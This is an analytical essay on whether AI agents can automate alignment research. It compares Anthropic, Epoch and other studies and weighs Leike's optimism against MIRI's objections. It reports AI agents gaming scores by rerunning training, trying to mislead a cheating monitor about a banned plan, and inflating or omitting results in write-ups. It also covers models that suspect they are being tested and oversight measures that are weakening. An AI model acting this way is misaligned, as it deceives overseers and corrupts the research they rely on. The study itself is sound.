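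They also used Petri, a tool for automated audits like those Leike relies on, which rates the worst thing a model does in a conversation. The retrained models did better on almost every fault and length of conversation. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The broader improvement therefore depended a good deal on the variety of tests, which people had chosen and read samples of.

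Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly damaged the model's general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. A company might not accept such a drop in a product.

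### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods of their own. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

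Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per cent. The human figure is the average for six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The people also had no chance to see an idea fail and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. For these reasons Chen and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable.

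The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of the chips for training.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so on problems of this kind the agents did not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to begin.

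The agents mostly started from published work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. An AI judge nevertheless gave the agents' winning methods and the human ideas similar marks for novelty. When the researchers accepted only ideas that the judge found sufficiently new, the resulting method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking and worse in the one for sycophancy.

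These results strengthen the case that AI is useful for alignment research well before it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The agents reduced faults that people had already defined and could measure, which MIRI never regarded as the hard part. But many alignment teams do this work every day, and if agents can take it over for a few hundred dollars, researchers are free to do other things.

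### Cheating, and who catches it

After each run, a monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating. It found such signs in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, an agent reran the same training in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan or made training data that imitated a test's format. Chen and colleagues reported no method that came from these attempts.

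Only 2.4 per cent of attempts included cheating, and most of it was petty. But Leike's plan depends on volume, and at that rate a million attempts would include 24,000 with cheating. The agents also had explicit rules and knew what they were for, yet some still planned how to present a banned idea as an acceptable one. An AI system can mislead its overseers even if it is only trying to get a better score.

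The confirmed cases of cheating came from using Claude Opus 4.8 to review work by other copies of the same model, and copies of one model may overlook the same things. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most of the cheating, because this model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it said this might not be true of future models. Developers who assume that people can check the agents' work therefore also rely on the agents continuing to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

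### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Most of the August study used a strong model to fix much weaker ones, but Leike's chain needs today's model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training, before most of Anthropic's alignment work on it. Sonnet 5 was slightly the weaker of the two, scoring 156 to 158 on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI.

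Sonnet 5 had to address all ten faults together and could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public data. It closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This is the most direct evidence yet for Leike's idea of using one aligned model to help build another, and it concerns the premise that developers can align a system well enough. But the step up in ability was tiny. The checkpoint had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was improving the checkpoint's score on the same kind of audit that produced the final result. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the good behaviour would survive prolonged further reinforcement learning, which is when Leike had feared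 that models would go wrong. A good audit score also cannot rule out that a model has a hidden aim.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in August, had much less success when nobody gave it a number to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their research questions. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who had supplied the question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would for a leading conference.

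One of the questions, from a team that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is close to alignment research. It was how the different characters a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its usual data.

Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on characters, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

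The agents could handle the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and committed to something weaker. One had planned about 42 hours of open exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

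The agents also made little use of good criticism. An AI reviewer read their drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, though it mixed serious ones with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiment.

This is relevant to Leike's hope that AI can help people judge research. The AI reviewer was right to reject these papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both were bad, so they can't tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything, including sound work.

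Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and they made their results easy to reproduce. This is encouraging for the premise about aligning the helper, although these agents had less to gain from cheating because they had no score to raise.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on superintelligence, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews.

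### A score may not be enough

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did have a score, and the agents still did badly. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a model learns by studying its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

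On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, according to the full report (Owen 2026).

Both models presented their results as better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher number, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion. Either way, researchers had to check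 every result themselves, which took back some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still could not match it. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, rebuilt part of the method without mentioning its source. So these models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

On usefulness before danger, this shows that U is higher for some kinds of research than Anthropic's experiments alone suggest. It is also a reason not to trust an agent's own account of its work. A failed experiment is useful to other researchers if it is reported honestly, but an inflated report can send them in the wrong direction.

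### Why some research is easier to automate

In both of Anthropic's experiments, an agent could find out within hours whether an idea worked. It could then combine published techniques and keep trying. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no such feedback. Epoch's agents had it, but they had to beat an already strong method by a wide margin, and small refinements were not enough. The studies also used different models, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor mattered.

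If automated researchers depend most on quick and reliable scores, much of alignment research will be late to benefit from them. Chen and colleagues name two problems that lack such scores: supervising work that people can't judge, and getting a model to reveal what it knows. These are much closer to what MIRI means by the alignment problem than sycophancy in a small chatbot is. Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves such "fuzzier" problems. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Researchers at Leike's company have thus given a reason why AI might help capabilities first, as Soares predicted in 2023.

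Kapoor and Narayanan think agents will bring quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making AI systems cheaper to run. But like Soares, they point out that any parts of research that stay slow will limit the overall pace.

In response, Wen and colleagues suggest that the main work of alignment researchers will shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents can improve on without gaming them. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods would let people train agents to judge problems that have no score. For instance, people might train Claude to plan research projects well, even if they could not always tell a good plan from a bad one.

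That would be a real advance, but designing the test would then be the hard part. If a test of honesty leaves out some kind of dishonesty, a thousand agents will optimise for the incomplete test. And some failures have no test yet because nobody has seen them. Chen and colleagues list this among the main risks of letting AI do alignment training, since a fault too slight to notice in today's models might be dangerous in their successors.

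The failures in open-ended research may not last long. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues from the evaluation group METR added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Models that suspect a test

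Any claim that a model is aligned well enough depends on tests, and newer models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The model was right that it was being tested, but considering that possibility is not the same as acting on it. The figure means that AISI had very few cases in which to find out whether Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it doesn't show that the model does. One of Bensinger's readers argued in 2022 that good behaviour proves little if a misaligned model would behave just as well under test. That argument depended on a model that could tell when it was being tested, which was hypothetical at the time.

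It would help to know how often, during ordinary work, the same model suspects it is being tested. If it does so just as often as in tests, it can't use the suspicion to tell the two apart, and its behaviour in tests is a better guide to its behaviour at work. If it seldom does, developers have more reason to worry. When Sonnet 5 was training the Opus checkpoint, Chen and colleagues took the related precaution of rejecting any solution that made the checkpoint more likely to recognise a test.

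Developers can also monitor a model while it works, usually by having another AI agent read its actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May. This matters for automated researchers because Anthropic checked for cheating by reading what the agents wrote to themselves.

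Teams of agents may need closer watching than single agents. Anthropic has also studied groups of AI agents working towards a shared goal, and found their solutions more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. Both of its experiments with automated researchers used teams, and Leike's plan has always involved many copies of an automated researcher.

### Leike's reading and MIRI's

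In January 2026, before either of the large experiments, Leike gave his view of the evidence in a post titled *Alignment is not solved*. He added in the subtitle that it "increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that when he first argued for optimism in 2022, it was much less certain how the technology would develop. He had since seen reinforcement learning produce some worrying models, including OpenAI's o1, which was often deceptive in evaluations, and then better-behaved ones.

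He does not treat this as a reason to relax. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he told Transformer.

The experiments since then fit his forecast that AI would do useful alignment research while it was still fairly safe. But they fall well short of his goal of a model that matches his own team and that the team trusts. An agent does not yet meet that standard if it chooses poor experiments and spends less than half its budget, or if it exaggerates its results.

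Yudkowsky and Soares made their main arguments before these experiments, but those arguments imply a fairly clear interpretation of the results. In their 2025 book, they wrote that solving alignment would take an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses. Agents that improve benchmark scores and then fail at open questions fall far short of that. From MIRI's point of view, such agents' limited ability both makes them safe and keeps them from solving alignment, so their success with sycophancy is little evidence about a system that could solve it.

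The gaming is also consistent with MIRI's view. When Wen and colleagues blocked the old shortcuts, their agents found new ones, like the AI in Soares's story about the biology laboratory. Those agents were trying to get a higher score on a small experiment, and the researchers could catch them and throw out the entry. Researchers would not be able to correct a failure this way on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

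MIRI's reading explains less well why the agents' faults were so limited. The agents cut corners on their assigned tasks, but none of these studies reports an agent pursuing an aim beyond those tasks. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents gave up attractive claims that their own data did not support. MIRI usually replies that a weak system has nothing to gain yet from behaving badly, but it could say this however well the agents behaved. MIRI therefore can't give much weight to good behaviour at this level, while Leike treats it as measurable progress.

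## How each side described the other's assumptions

MIRI and Leike drew different conclusions from the same experiments, and both described in writing what they thought the other side believed. Some of these descriptions are accurate, some are true of only some people on that side, and a few are wrong.

### Leike on MIRI

Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that MIRI and researchers close to it "have a strong belief" that good alignment research requires consequentialist reasoning. One commenter called this a misunderstanding and said that approximately zero of these researchers believed it. According to the commenter, they thought it important to *understand* consequentialist reasoning, including where it appears and why it works. This is a view about what alignment researchers should study, whereas Leike had described one about what they must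 be able to do.

Another reader cited the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, arguing that Yudkowsky held there that any AI able to produce a good enough alignment plan must be good at consequentialist reasoning. The reader thought, but was not certain, that Soares agreed. The first commenter conceded after noticing that Leike's sentence came under a heading about AI systems "too dangerous to run".

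Yudkowsky had told Ngo that even designing a scientific experiment is a kind of planning. His later discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is better evidence of his views because in it he corrects a summary of them. In a draft account of the debate with Ngo, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought it plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI with little consequentialist reasoning could do the alignment research people needed. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was "just not plausible". He said such systems would be dangerous because of "the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they did it.

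Leike described Yudkowsky's belief correctly but gave a different reason for it. Leike's reason was that a researcher who can't reason this way will fail to foresee how a smart AI would seek power. Yudkowsky's was that any research good enough to save the world requires dangerous capabilities. This weakens Leike's reply that a theorem prover would be both safe and useful, because Yudkowsky could agree that the prover was safe and still ask whether its theorems would help save the world.

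Leike's heading, that only AI systems too dangerous to run can do alignment research, also needs a qualification. Shah suggested a more careful wording to Yudkowsky, that AI that helps enough to make a real difference is "almost certainly already dangerous". Even that wording describes the views of Yudkowsky and Soares better than those of MIRI as a whole, since some of their colleagues had more hope for ordinary alignment research.

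Leike also asked his critics what would count as success, and whether they would be impressed if an AI wrote papers on embedded agency that specialists considered real progress. MIRI's researchers had developed this topic, which is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Leike warned that people who "fundamentally distrust" all alignment research by AI might miss a big opportunity.

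He did not attribute that distrust to MIRI, and it would not fit Yudkowsky, who told Shah that he had his own list of ideas for using machine learning to make models easier to understand and would like somebody to test them. Yudkowsky expected about three in sixty to work. He objected that success would give people stronger evidence that a model was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it.

On AXRP, Filan put a version of MIRI's objection to Leike, asking which problems the automated researcher would solve that people would not already have solved in order to build it. Leike said he wasn't sure he understood the question. When Filan came back to it, Leike answered that a superintelligence would be harder to align because it would be much smarter and faster and could work in every field. He added that people would want far more confidence in the result than a set of experiments could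 give them. This is a good answer, but his first reaction suggests that he did not see aligning the automated researcher and aligning a superintelligence as similar enough for the question to arise, whereas MIRI sees them as nearly the same task.

### MIRI on OpenAI's plan

Rob Bensinger called the 2022 plan a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", while Leike called the helper "sufficiently aligned". Both phrases can describe the same system. Leike wrote that the model "doesn't have to be fully aligned" and that people would have to mistrust it and discard any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate. Such a model is relatively unaligned compared with an AI that people could safely put in charge of everything. Bensinger's phrase would be mistaken only if it meant that OpenAI intended to rely on an AI that was working against it.

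In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly to "strong superalignment", in which the AI itself solves the alignment problem. The label implies a weaker version, in which AI only assists people. The distinction is fair to OpenAI because its researchers had made both kinds of claims.

The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, describes the Superalignment programme more loosely, as an attempt to get AIs "to do our alignment homework for us". This describes the goal accurately, since OpenAI wanted to hand over almost all of the intellectual work. But it leaves out the work OpenAI kept for people, who had to align the first AI researcher and then check its work. The supplement argues separately that people could not check it, because they can't tell right solutions from wrong ones.

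The supplement also suggests that Anthropic has adopted "make AIs somehow solve the problem" as a central part of its strategy. The word "somehow" is unfair to the early steps, because Leike's colleagues have published what their agents worked on, how they scored the results and how the agents cheated. It is fairer to the last step. Leike told AXRP that a real solution for superintelligence would look quite different from today's methods and might involve a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but that he did not know what it would look like and did not think anyone did.

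Another passage describes people who plan to train an AI until it "mostly acts nice superficially" and then pray that this lasts. That description does not fit Leike, who writes in *Alignment is not solved* that current methods will work less well once people no longer understand what models are doing, and calls this an unsolved problem. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, and he admits that it made little progress.

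In 2021, before OpenAI published its plan, Yudkowsky told Shah that optimists describe helpful AI so abstractly that they can imagine a different system for each question. They imagine it designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah did not accept that this described him. He thought pessimists were just as vague about how people would build a superintelligence and why it would be misaligned enough to kill everyone.

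Yudkowsky's diagnosis fits part of Leike's 2022 case, which moved between AI that assisted researchers and AI that did the research itself. Shah's complaint also has some merit. When he asked for a concrete story, Yudkowsky suggested scaling up something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by planning ahead. A year later, the first reason Leike gave for optimism was that AI had moved away from agents trained from scratch on games. Yudkowsky meant MuZero only as an illustration, because he did not want to publish any less obvious idea that might work. Still, someone who pictures MuZero will find OpenAI's plan much more frightening than someone who pictures ChatGPT.

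### MIRI's response of March 2025

OpenAI later published a page about its approach to safety. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* followed in March 2025, as part of a series in which each piece gives only its author's views. It identifies OpenAI's most central assumption as the belief that the company could build a powerful AI to solve alignment for it. OpenAI's wording was more cautious, stating that "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence" but that this was not yet proven. The response quotes this caveat, and its interpretation is correct given the company's earlier plans.

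The response takes a less certain position than Yudkowsky on the main question, saying that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe, or whether the two levels are "meaningfully different". Leike had also treated this as an open question, but he wanted to answer it by measuring models as they improved. The response calls on companies to stop racing towards superintelligence, arguing that a company that is wrong about the two levels could kill everyone.

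The response also accuses OpenAI of reversing the burden of proof. Leike, who had left OpenAI by then, wrote in 2022 that developers must show that each new system is sufficiently aligned. This demand is weaker than MIRI's because a company could meet it for each model without ever showing that its overall plan was safe.

One of the response's criticisms is mistaken. OpenAI's page gave its 2022 experiment with AI-written critiques as an example of a safety method that scales. The response objects that a year later OpenAI said its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The two statements are consistent, because OpenAI was talking about techniques such as RLHF, and AI critics were an early version of its proposed remedy. OpenAI was still being optimistic, since nobody had shown that the remedy would scale far enough.

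The response's case is stronger on containment. OpenAI's page proposed remote monitoring and secure containment without warning that a superintelligence could probably get round them. Sam Altman had written in 2015 that he did not expect such measures to stop much beyond accidents. Leike had also written that his own safeguards "won't protect us against a super smart system that wants to break out".

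| Description | Whose view or plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good alignment research needs consequentialist reasoning | MIRI and researchers close to it | Accurate of some members only, including Yudkowsky |
| Only AI too dangerous to run can do alignment research | MIRI and researchers close to it | Accurate of some members only, and only for research that would make a real difference |
| "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI" | OpenAI, 2022 | Accurate if it means less than fully aligned |
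| "do our alignment homework for us" | Superalignment team | Accurate about the goal, but leaves out the checking |
| "make AIs somehow solve the problem" | Anthropic | Accurate about the last step, mistaken about the early ones |
| A powerful AI will solve alignment for the company | OpenAI, 2025 | Accurate, though firmer than OpenAI's wording |
| OpenAI contradicted itself about AI critics | OpenAI, 2025 | Mistaken |

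### Four terms with more than one meaning

Some of the two sides' most direct contradictions come from using the same words differently.

| Term | Leike | Yudkowsky and Soares | Once the meaning is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | "a much weaker system can help us on our kind of alignment research" | Wanting a safe AI that does alignment research is like asking for "nonwet water" | The contradiction disappears, but they still disagree about how far modest help can go |
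| Solve alignment | "We're not trying to solve all alignment problems" | People can't trust the necessary AI "before you've solved the alignment problem" | Both agree that people must solve something first, but not how much |
| Human-level | If humans can align superintelligence, "a human-level automated researcher can figure it out as well" | "A merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either" | The statements are compatible, but the two sides differ on whether research at the best human level is enough |
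| Aligned | "simple interventions are very effective at steering the model" | "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI" | The statements are compatible, but the disagreement about more capable models remains |

Yudkowsky told Shah that people could mean three things by AI helping with alignment. The first was a very smart AI that could give people a textbook from the future on how to build a safe superintelligence, but he expected an AI that capable to kill them. The second was a weak AI that could safely help with literature reviews, which he thought would not change the outcome. He said that if literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on having humans do them. The third was using machine learning to translate parts of a model's internals into human language. He had always expected people to try this, but did not expect it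 to be enough.

Shah meant the third kind of help, and he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about its value. Leike's remark about weaker systems also described modest help, mostly with experiments, so Yudkowsky could have accepted it. But Leike hoped that modest help with aligning one model after another would eventually produce what Yudkowsky expected only from the textbook.

The two sides also mean different work by "solving" alignment. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people who tackle the problem directly usually end up trying to understand much more about intelligence and how to craft it, and that scientists have made only a small amount of progress on this in seventy years. Leike's 2026 examples of measurable alignment research are closer to engineering, and include automated audits and automated attacks on a model's safeguards. An AI could do very well on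 all of these without making progress on the problem MIRI has in mind.

Both sides agree that people have to align the first AI researcher themselves. Leike thinks this is a much smaller problem than aligning superintelligence. A critic of the book suggested online that an AI people could trust with year-long research tasks would probably be enough. A defender of the book replied that such an AI would be "more like a solution to the alignment problem" than anything that existed, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

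The two sentences about *human-level* AI can both be true if human researchers can't solve the problem, even though they seem to contradict each other. Leike's sentence begins with "if", so its claim is conditional, and the book's ends with "either", which implies that human researchers can't solve the problem.

The two sides also use the term for different machines. Leike told Filan that he expected to automate one type of task at a time rather than replace employees one by one. His helper could therefore be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The book is about a "general-purpose" AI. MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI risk describes the leading companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". That is a fair account of the companies' goal, but Leike asked for less from the helper in 2022. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether a great many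 fast copies of a top researcher could find an answer that human researchers have missed.

*Aligned* is the hardest of the four to clear up, because Leike's sentence is about behaviour and the supplement's is about desires. Developers could be good at changing what a model does without being able to choose what it wants. Leike says it would be "pretty easy" to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude, which suggests that the good behaviour depends on training that developers could reverse.

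Both sides cite a 2025 incident in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". Leike lists it among the worrying signs of that year, then points to later models from other companies that behaved better. The supplement calls it part of a "regular stream of spectacular mishaps" and predicts more. It argues that training an AI to behave well while it is "young" has little effect on what it will pursue once it is far more capable. Leike expects models to improve in small enough steps for developers to adapt their safeguards.

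Rewording would not remove that disagreement. The book's defender doubted that solving one alignment problem helps much with the next. For example, developers might stop an AI overseer from making up facts, which would make it a better overseer but hardly any better at stopping the next model from flattering its users. If most alignment problems are like this, each new model will need solutions that its predecessor has not learned, and small steps will help less than Leike hopes.
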